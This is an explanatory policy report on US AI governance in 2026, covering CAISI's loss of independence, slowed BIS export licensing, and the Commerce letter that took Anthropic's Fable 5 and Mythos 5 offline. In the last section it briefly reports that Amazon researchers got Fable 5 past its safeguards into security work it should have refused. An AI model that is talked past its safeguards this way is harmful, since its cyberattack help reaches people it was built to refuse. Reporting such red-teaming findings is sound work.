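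A planned change in who supervises the staff matters more. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Kratsios, the director of OSTP. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story, adding that neither the White House nor the department could immediately be reached for comment.

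According to a senior Commerce official in the same story, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the office six months earlier. That would have been around April, the month Burns arrived and left. If the official is right, the White House was already helping to run CAISI when Cairncross and others told it to stop publishing.

In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press about a looser arrangement, in which CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the office. It is unclear whether this request was a milder form of the October plan or a separate step, and whether the three officials have moved.

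Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings, including those on cybersecurity and biological weapons, to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts carry out policy. Others think working closer to Trump could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money.

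The supporters have a point about influence, because an office that reports to the people who make the decisions may be more likely to be heard. CAISI's staff had tested Anthropic's models before the Commerce Department restricted them in June, but Transformer found that their work had little effect on the decision. Still, the evidence so far favours the critics. One of the two new supervisors named in October was reportedly among those who ordered the halt to publication. The office had also received no extra money by November, when the Associated Press still reported its allocation as $10 million a year.

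CAISI has never been legally independent. The Commerce Secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure, could always appoint and dismiss its director. Two things protected its findings in practice. Its staff worked in a measurement agency with a reputation for neutrality, and they could publish results that anyone could check. Either safeguard can disappear without a formal decision that Congress or the press would notice, and both have weakened since June.

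### Eight measures

The office's record looks quite different depending on what one counts.

| Measure | 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Open, without a statute | Open, without a statute |
| Name | US AI Safety Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Mission | AI safety in general | Security risks, foreign models and resisting foreign regulation |
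| Leadership | One director from February | Acting director since July, the third head of the year |
| Staff | Small and growing | Small, after departures |
| Money | $10 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Published output | Guidance, and reports on new American models | Guidance, and reports on Chinese models until July |
| Independence | Part of the Commerce Department | Staff also report informally to the White House |

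After the office's existence, its funding has been the most stable of these, but a flat budget is not much of an achievement when models have become far more capable and the number of developers with agreements has grown from two in 2024 to five. The British institute's annual funding is about eight times CAISI's according to the Associated Press and almost six times according to Transformer. The two figures roughly agree once the loan is counted.

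Staff continuity is harder to judge, since the available reports give no headcount for either year. Transformer estimated in July that the British institute had more than three times as many people. It also reported that Paul Christiano was still head of AI safety, and that CAISI was widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington. The Associated Press mentioned further departures in November without saying how many. Senior experts who stay through two changes of name and several changes of director probably do more for continuity than the office's name does. A move to the White House would also affect them most.

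The office's mission has changed less than its new name suggests. It still focuses on testing whether AI can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and someone who cares mainly about those dangers could fairly say that it has kept its purpose. But it has dropped the broader idea of safety, and the public can see much less of the results. The current mission statement gives CAISI the lead on "unclassified" evaluations, while the June order put other agencies in charge of the classified ones. CAISI cannot freely publish its findings, even though its share of the testing is unclassified.

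### Why it survived

CAISI survived without a statute. The simplest explanation is that the people who could have closed it found it useful, and few people with influence wanted it gone.

Companies have supported the office. When Lutnick renamed it, two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, welcomed the change, and the latter urged the administration to work with Congress to give the office enough resources. A year later, in the week the administration signed the June order, OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI. Voluntary tests give developers expert advice, a single point of contact in the government and evidence that they take safety seriously, without the threat of a fine. They also make it easier to argue that compulsory rules are unnecessary. Companies have good reason to support an office that has no power over them, but their support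 might not last if its powers changed.

The office also had support from politicians in both parties. When it survived in 2025 under a new name, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation credited support from lawmakers, industry and the public, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The group favours such testing and had reason to present the renaming as a success, but later support in Congress has borne out its account. Budd and Khanna, who disagree about a great deal, both wrote to the administration in the summer of 2026 to defend CAISI's work.

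Lutnick's support was probably decisive, since he could have closed the office. In 2025 he gave it a new name and a mission that the White House could accept, and in 2026 his department signed agreements with three more developers. But depending on his support also left the office subject to his decisions. His department replaced Burns, and he reportedly invited the White House to get involved. In May the department also removed a section describing the new agreements from its website without explanation, although the agreements appear to have continued. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) was still describing them in June.

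The work on Chinese models gave the administration its own reason to keep CAISI. Few other parts of the government could show, with published evidence, how far behind Chinese developers were. The GLM-5.2 report rated the best open-weight model of its day roughly level with an American model from about six months earlier, a finding useful to officials arguing over export controls and to companies choosing software. This was also the part of CAISI's work that returned to public view within weeks of the June halt. The reports on new American models, which were the reason for the 2024 agreements, have no comparable supporter in the administration.

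## What have staff losses and personal control done to export licensing at BIS?

BIS has a full statute and CAISI does not, so BIS's record is the best available test of whether legislation keeps an agency stable. BIS has fared worse than CAISI on several counts, though not because its legal powers were cut. Its headcount has fallen by about a fifth since 2024, the average licence application took 63% longer in 2025 than in 2023, and the bureau added no names to its main blacklist of foreign companies for at least nine months from October 2025.

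BIS became central to AI risk policy because it controls chip exports. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train and run the most capable models, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to sell the most advanced chips to China, and it has revised those controls repeatedly since. Export control is the government's strongest compulsory power over who can build advanced AI, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department also used it on Anthropic's models.

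### What the statute settles

Congress passed ECRA in August 2018 as part of a defence bill and gave it no expiry date. The act authorises BIS to regulate exports, onward shipments between foreign countries and transfers within them, according to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). It also lets the bureau keep the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies and people it judges a threat to US security or foreign policy. A listed company can generally buy controlled US goods only with a licence, which BIS usually refuses.

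ECRA also requires BIS to report to Congress every year and gives the committees that oversee the bureau access to confidential licence information. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the act in November 2026 to publish details of applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China.

The act leaves BIS to decide which chips need a licence, which Chinese companies belong on the list and how many licences to grant. Its stated purposes are broad and include restricting exports "if necessary to further significantly the foreign policy of the United States". In a July 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited these purposes when it objected to using chip controls as leverage in trade talks. But the foreign policy clause weakens that objection, since a president can describe a trade truce as foreign policy.

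### How an application moves through the agencies

An exporter applies through an online system, and a BIS licensing officer checks the product, the buyer and the intended use. BIS normally has nine days to refer the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to respond. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an operating committee that Commerce chairs, then to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board and then to the president. The agencies must settle the application or send it to the president within 90 days.

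The 90-day limit comes from the 1995 executive order on licensing, so the executive branch could change it without Congress. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the limit statutory in a July 2026 letter to Lutnick and Kessler, but her footnote cites a BIS regulation.

The Entity List has its own committee, with members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Under these rules Commerce cannot block a listing that the other departments want, but it chairs the committee and BIS publishes the list, so a Commerce official can delay a listing by not acting.

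### From acting heads to Jeffrey Kessler

Acting officials ran BIS for the first two months of Trump's second term. During that time, licensing officers were told to stop processing applications, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation (full text in TTNews, *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*). Bloomberg cited a person familiar with the matter and photographs of an officer's written procedures. The pause lasted for months and was still in force in March 2025, so the slowdown began before the current head arrived.

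Jeffrey Kessler, a trade lawyer who had worked in the Commerce Department in Trump's first term, became head of BIS as under secretary in March 2025. He had told the Senate that he would "seek to fully utilize the tools that Congress has given BIS". By August some staff were complaining to Reuters that he micromanaged the bureau (*US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals*, Marine Link, 2025). He urged staff soon after he arrived to limit their contact with companies, and later asked them to record all meetings on a spreadsheet. Sources also said that it was hard to get his office's approval to attend meetings with other agencies. Kessler did not respond to Reuters.

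Several people told Bloomberg that since 2025 Kessler has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every export licence, and that he has an IT system for doing so. Earlier under secretaries rarely weighed in on individual applications, and the regulations give the under secretary no defined role except in deciding appeals. People familiar with the matter said that when companies complain about delays, he tells them to call him to get a licence approved. Lutnick reportedly often demands the final word too, and has delayed chip licences and staff travel.

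It is unclear how many applications Kessler reads. At the 2025 rate, BIS decides roughly 120 each working day, so spending two minutes on each would take him about four hours. He may only glance at most of them, or stop a few while the rest go through. Even a veto he seldom uses could slow licensing if officers wait for his office before issuing anything.

Commerce Department spokespeople declined to comment to Bloomberg. A person familiar with the bureau's operations disputed much of the account, saying that the claims about Lutnick were false and that tighter control had not caused a backlog. In February 2026 Kessler told an all-staff meeting that there was no pause in licensing, and some of those present groaned, according to people familiar with his remarks. The person who disputed Bloomberg's account also denied this. A White House spokesman said the close control was deliberate, a "nimble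 and hands-on approach" after years in which, he said, officials had approved exports too easily.

Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the under secretary's duties in Trump's first term and is now outside the administration, praised Kessler for replacing Biden's planned national limits on chip exports with case-by-case terms for countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nikakhtar considers these terms stricter, but outsiders cannot easily check because the terms are confidential.

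### Reconciling the figures

The published numbers on BIS come from several sources and do not all measure the same thing.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Source of the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, whole bureau | About 530 in 2024 | 101 fewer by April 2026 (19%) | Federal personnel office, in TTNews |
| Staff, licensing and rule-writing unit | 218 budgeted in 2024 | Nearly a fifth gone by April 2026 | Bloomberg's count, in TTNews |
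| Average time, all applications | 38 days in fiscal 2023 | 62 days in 2025 | Warren's Senate Banking Committee letter |
| Average time, chip exports to allies | Not published | 76 days in early 2025 | Semiconductor Industry Association, in TTNews |
| Applications processed | 37,943 in fiscal 2023 | 30,500 in 2025 | Warren's Senate Banking Committee letter |
| Additions to the Entity List | 465 in 2023 | None from 9 October 2025 to late July 2026 | Warren's Senate Banking Committee letter |

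The two staff figures are compatible. A loss of 101 people, or 19% of staff, implies a workforce of about 530. Vacancies probably explain most of the gap between that number and GAO's 585 funded positions.

The two processing times differ because they cover different exports. The 76-day average is a trade association's figure for its members' chip shipments to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain in the first half of 2025. Some of these were older chips, so it is not an estimate for AI chips. It also covers the months of the licensing pause, and the companies that supplied the data wanted faster approvals. The 62-day average covers all kinds of goods and comes from official reporting cited in Warren's letter, so it is the better guide to the bureau as a whole.

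Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that the number of processed licences fell by roughly 25% in 2025, whereas Warren's figure of 30,500 is 20% below the average for 2019 to 2023. The two comparisons may use different baselines and cover different 12-month periods. Warren's figure comes from BIS's report for fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September. The bureau's unnamed defender blamed the fall partly on the 43-day government shutdown, which began on 1 October 2025. The shutdown can therefore help explain a drop over the calendar year, but not the drop in the official figure.

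The same person said that applications fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025, which is a stronger point. If that is right, lower demand could account for more than half of the fall in licences processed. But it cannot explain why each application took longer, since fewer applications should have shortened waits.

Estimates of the backlog vary as well. Reuters reported thousands of stalled applications in August 2025, and one US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. A month later The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) put the number at tens of thousands. The lower estimate fits the official data better. If BIS receives about 84 applications a day and each takes 62 days on average, about 5,000 are pending at any time. That is a minimum, because the average excludes applications that are still pending.

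Warren's letter contradicts itself on the Entity List. She writes that BIS had made no additions since 9 October 2025, but later asks why it had made only four in 2026. The four are probably Federal Register updates, which the letter also mentions and which don't always add a company.

### Who left

The losses were heaviest among people who would be hard to replace. Ten of the 12 most senior posts in the licensing and rule-writing unit had changed hands since the start of 2025, and some had had three occupants. At least 13 people had left posts at director level or above, and nine of them had worked at the bureau for a decade or more, under presidents of both parties. Those who departed included the director in charge of semiconductor licences and, according to some of Bloomberg's sources, at least 15 licensing officers.

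The unit has no permanent head either. The White House withdrew its nominee, Landon Heid, in 2025, and by April 2026 the acting head, Steven Haines, was due to move to another part of the department. An office that worked on export controls with allies was empty. Another, which restricts imports of risky technology, had lost about half of its roughly 85 people. The unnamed defender of the bureau in Bloomberg's report said many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked.

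Congress increased BIS's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for hundreds of enforcement posts. The bureau aimed to have 100 more staff by July 2026, which would have almost restored its headcount without replacing the licensing experts, such as engineers who know which chipmaking tools a Chinese factory needs.

### Three rules under one statute

The AI Diffusion Rule was the Biden administration's most ambitious use of ECRA. BIS issued it in January 2025, a week before Trump took office. It sorted countries into three groups, capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy, and for the first time controlled exports of the weights, or learned parameters, of the most capable closed AI models. In May, just before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule.

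No replacement for the rule had appeared by August 2025. The department later drafted one but withdrew it, and Warren was still complaining about the lack of a replacement in July 2026. ECRA allowed Biden's officials to write the rule and Trump's officials to drop it without replacing it.

BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, under Kessler. It extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on the list, closing a loophole that let a blacklisted firm buy through a subsidiary. Days later, China announced broad limits on exports of rare earth magnets and cited the rule as part of the reason. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that career staff had warned Kessler the rule would be hard to implement, though an unnamed defender of the bureau disputed this.

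Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce at the end of October, and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year as part of it. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce. The extension notice cites ECRA as its authority, as the original rule did. The rule has applied for about six weeks, and whether it applies again depends on talks with China.

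In mid-November 2026 BIS issued a third rule, on chips and remote computing. Chinese companies had been able to rent time on advanced chips in other countries without importing any. Exporters now need a licence for chips that will go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of smuggling, with an exemption for American-owned buyers there. It also makes it harder for a factory to show that chips it produces for an unapproved designer fall outside the controls.

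BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). BIS still held the legal authority, so the rule had to appear in its name, but the president could have other officials write it.

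### The Nvidia investigations

The rule came out of a scandal over a Singapore company, Megaspeed International, which had signed more than $13 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to Reuters. US investigators suspected it of helping to get AI chips into China. Megaspeed denies smuggling and says it takes export law "extremely seriously".

The New York Times reported in November 2026 that Commerce investigators had worked on the case for months when it suddenly stopped in late 2025 (quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention*, 2026). Axios reported that the case then went to the Justice Department (cited in Raw Story's *GOP leader calls out Trump official as 'the one that's guilty'*, 2026). These accounts may partly describe the same event, since a transfer would also have ended the Commerce investigators' work.

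The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) says that Teter raised Megaspeed with Kessler in 2025, and that Kessler directed him to the enforcement officials handling such cases. When Teter asked them about the investigation, they reportedly replied that it would be "highly unusual" to discuss one that was still open. The committee's Republican majority, whose chairman is a critic of Kessler, wrote the summary. It does not show that Kessler told the officials to stop investigating.

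Teter also described how Kessler handled sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that Trump had decided in December 2025 to allow into China. In early 2026 Kessler sent him draft security conditions for the sales. Teter shared them with Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, which the Pentagon has designated a Chinese military company. He collected their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call between US agencies. Regulators often ask companies whether a condition is workable, but prospective buyers much less often edit terms meant to protect the United States from them.

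The scandal became public in the week of 9 November, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence reportedly suspects of spying for China. He told Congress that he did not believe she was a Chinese agent, and Nvidia has since reinstated him. On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted to put Megaspeed on an export control list for months. Commerce "has the pen", he said in an Associated Press story carried by The Korea Times, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). On 15 November, BIS announced the rule that Treasury had helped write.

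Bessent also said that Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chips better than the H100. That seems to conflict with Trump's approval of the H200, which is a better chip.

### Did enforcement weaken?

Some evidence, however, suggests that export enforcement remains strong. In July 2025 the design software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, one of the largest penalties in the bureau's history. The Justice Department announced a crackdown on a network smuggling H200 chips hours before Trump's decision to allow their sale, according to a Senate Banking Committee protest letter (2025). The Commerce Department says that Kessler "has made export controls stronger than ever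 before" and that Lutnick has full confidence in him.

Penalties are a poor guide to current enforcement because cases take years. The Cadence and Applied Materials settlements concerned exports from 2022 or earlier, and much of the investigative work predated Kessler. The allegations about Lutnick's department concern newer cases. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former officials described "chaos" under Lutnick and a failure to act on evidence of smuggling. According to International Business Times' *Commerce Investigators Sent Nvidia Cases to FBI After Being Thwarted Within Department* (2026), four anonymous sources told CBS that dozens of inquiries into diverted Nvidia chips had stalled and that investigators had started passing cases to the FBI. Lutnick's spokesman called the allegations "completely false".

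*Lutnick Pulled Agents From US AI Chip Security* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick moved agents who enforce the chip controls to his personal security detail. The department confirmed the moves but said they were temporary assignments in response to credible threats. Extra money for enforcement does not help much if the secretary can assign the agents to other work.

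### Staff, habits and trade policy

The loss of staff could by itself explain the drop in licences. BIS processed about 174 applications per budgeted post in its licensing and rule-writing unit in fiscal 2023. With nearly a fifth of the unit's staff gone and 30,500 applications, the ratio is almost the same. This is only suggestive, because some of the staff left after fiscal 2025 and the unit includes people who do not handle licences. The fall in applications and the pause of early 2025 could also each explain part of the drop.

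The bureau also had to take on new work. It investigated whole industries to help set Trump's tariffs and vetted large chip sales to the Middle East, and from February 2026 the war in Iran diverted senior officials. Even a fully staffed bureau might have slowed down.

Kessler's habits explain the longer waits for routine exports better than trade talks with China do, since the talks give no reason to delay a shipment of older chips to Canada. Kessler's predecessors, including Nikakhtar in Trump's first term, managed without an under secretary's veto on nearly every licence, so the practice is not inherent to a Trump administration. The cause should be clearer once BIS has a new under secretary or has rebuilt its licensing staff. If the waits shorten under a new head before the experts are replaced, Kessler's methods were probably the main cause.

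Presidential trade policy explains most of what happened to the rules and the Entity List. The list stopped growing three weeks before the truce with Xi, and Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek. The truce also explains the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Megaspeed fits this explanation less well because it is based in Singapore and several departments wanted to restrict it, which suggests that Commerce's leadership was responsible in that case.

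Approvals followed the president's priorities too. The data in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) show requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000, some of them for Alibaba and Tencent. BIS approved those sales while it was struggling to process ordinary ones. Approving a few very large orders takes far less labour than clearing thousands of small ones, but someone still had to decide which to handle first.

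On 6 December the Republican senator John Kennedy threatened to take export controls away from Lutnick (Carter, 2026, *Kennedy threatens to strip Lutnick of export controls over China chip scrutiny*). Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. Moving export controls to another department would remove Lutnick and Kessler from the process, but it would not bring back the licensing experts, and the new department's head would still answer to a president who was willing to trade controls for a truce.

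## How did one official's letter take two AI models offline?

BIS was taking an average of two months to process a licence when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used its powers to shut down two of the world's most capable AI models in an evening. On Friday 12 June 2026, he wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, and the company switched both off for everyone. Lutnick withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

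### Eighteen days

Anthropic had released the two products, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British testing institute and others had helped it test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

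Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do security work it should have refused. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House. An administration official told Axios that Lutnick wrote the letter because officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the models.

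The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and the company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it could comply only by cutting off all users.

On Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On Monday Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, joined them. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees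 but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique in Amazon's report, and Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. The public got Fable 5 back the next day.

### How a letter can require a licence

Part 744 of the export rules restricts exports according to who will use them and for what, even when the goods would not otherwise need a licence. Several of its sections let BIS extend a restriction to a particular company by informing it, hence the name "is-informed letter". Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) describes these provisions as already standard in its rules on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological uses. Congress endorsed the method in 2018 when it passed ECRA, which requires the Commerce Secretary to set up ways of notifying people "individually by specific notice" (U.S. Code, *Additional authorities*). BIS had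 used these letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick cited two powers in his letter to Anthropic. The first was section 744.22(b), part of a set of controls that BIS wrote in 2021 to carry out ECRA. It lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a group of embargoed states such as Iran and North Korea. BIS presumes it will refuse any application under this section, so a licence requirement is close to a ban. Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals from every country, including allies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*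 (2026) calls that worldwide reach unprecedented, although the law firm accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave some factual basis for the intelligence risk.

The other power was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA on emerging technologies. It allows "interim controls", and one example in the U.S. Code text is informing a person that they need a licence. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. It applies only to technologies that the government has identified through a process that involves the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and must include a period for public comment. Officials are very unlikely to have completed that process for two models that were three days old. They might argue that an earlier finding about AI in general covered the models, but Lutnick's letter gave no facts to support the restrictions, according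 to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times.

Lutnick did not have to give notice or hold a hearing, because the ECRA exemption that lets BIS issue rules within days also covers letters. The exemption, printed as U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), rules out most court review as well. The same section requires the president to notify two congressional committees before changing the export regulations, but a letter to one company does not change those regulations, so Lutnick did not have to notify the committees.

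### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick could require a licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer. When someone in Paris uses Fable 5, they type a question and a server sends back an answer, but the model stays where it is. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control, each of which would justify a different restriction.

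| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Anthropic's foreign employees | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Particular answers, such as help with building cyberattack tools | Foreign users who get those answers | Lutnick's letter did not mention any |
| Use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use as a service |

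The models' weights were the best fit for export control law. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But controlling the weights would not have restricted the public's access to the models, and it would have barred some foreign researchers who could fix the problem from working with the weights.

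Only the third theory covers everything that Lutnick restricted, and the bureau's own opinions contradict it. Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that providing computing power over the internet is not subject to the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014) reached the same conclusion about people abroad who use software on an American server, but added that there "may be export of technology in this context", which gives the government some support for the theory.

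The government's best argument may be distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. A foreign laboratory that asks enough questions can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing so. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. With effort, engineers can work backwards from a program's machine-readable form to its source code, but the deemed export rule does not cover the machine-readable form. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every answer one.

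According to the same essay, the export rules lack a limit that applies to emergency sanctions, which cannot restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. That seems wrong for one of the two powers Lutnick cited. The emerging technology section of ECRA forbids controls on anything covered by 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), which contains the protection for informational materials. If a model's answers count as informational materials, Lutnick could not use the ECRA section to restrict them.

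The House also seems to have doubted that BIS could control remote use, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau that power. On the available evidence, Lutnick probably had authority over foreign employees who handled the weights, but probably not over the public.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court to throw out the directive, arguing that it went beyond ECRA. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, before any judge had ruled on that argument. The withdrawal removed most of the reason for a court to decide it.

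### Who checked the decision

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that no other department had formally reviewed the letter and that none had to. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that State, Defense and Energy review licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters. He was probably right about the military intelligence rule, which has no such requirement. His answer is weaker for the emerging technology power, because Congress required several departments to identify the technology first.

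Kessler would not say whether Jassy had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, describing the letter as the result of the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. But Transformer had found that CAISI's testing had little effect on the decision. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary of their view is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that Lutnick had found inadequate.

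Members of both parties objected to the process. On 18 June the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and the Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu sent Lutnick twelve questions, printed in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military intelligence risk, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement.

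### Security concern or pressure on a critic?

Officials described the letter as a last resort. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that people could get round Fable's safeguards and that the result could help make a working cyberweapon. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused because it put its product ahead of safety. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily.

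Anthropic thought that the government had overreacted to a minor finding. It said at the time that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It later found in tests that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws. The government did not restrict any of those models. Anthropic also seems to have had very little time to respond. Reuters' source said the daily meetings began when the administration "contacted the company on Friday". If that was the first contact about the problem, Anthropic had a few hours before the letter arrived.

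People suspect Lutnick of a grudge because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter as proof that he had been right to drop the company. Lutnick addressed his first letter to Amodei but the later ones to another executive, Tom Brown, which Spencer Fane's lawyers read as a way around a personal quarrel. In August, federal judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling makes retaliation by Lutnick more plausible but doesn't show that it happened, because it concerned a different department and decision.

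The government's treatment of OpenAI is evidence that hostility towards Anthropic was not its only motive. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process was not ideal. Lutnick also lifted the controls once Anthropic had dealt with the specific weakness, which he need not have done if the aim was only to punish the company. The worry about safeguards was probably genuine, but the bad relationship may explain why officials moved so quickly from a request to a worldwide ban.

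### Three ways to read the case

The letter is strong evidence for the view that officials matter most. Ten days before it, Trump had signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing of models before release. Lutnick imposed a licence three days after release, which followed the order's wording but hardly its spirit. No law changed between 9 June and 1 July. The models went offline, came partly back and then came fully back because Lutnick signed three letters. But Cairncross, Sacks and others in or close to the White House were also involved, and another Commerce Secretary under the same president might well have signed the same letter.

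A supporter of legislation can point out that, by the administration's account, officials asked Anthropic to act before the letter and it declined. Lutnick then threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" under ECRA, and the company complied the same evening while insisting that he was mistaken. Neither an appointee nor an executive order can create a criminal penalty. The government's power under ECRA also influenced companies that never received a letter. Kessler told the July hearing that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

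ECRA was also an awkward tool for officials worried about cyberattacks. Congress wrote it to control exports, so they had to describe the danger as one of foreign military intelligence, and the letter did not restrict American citizens. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital would have lost access.

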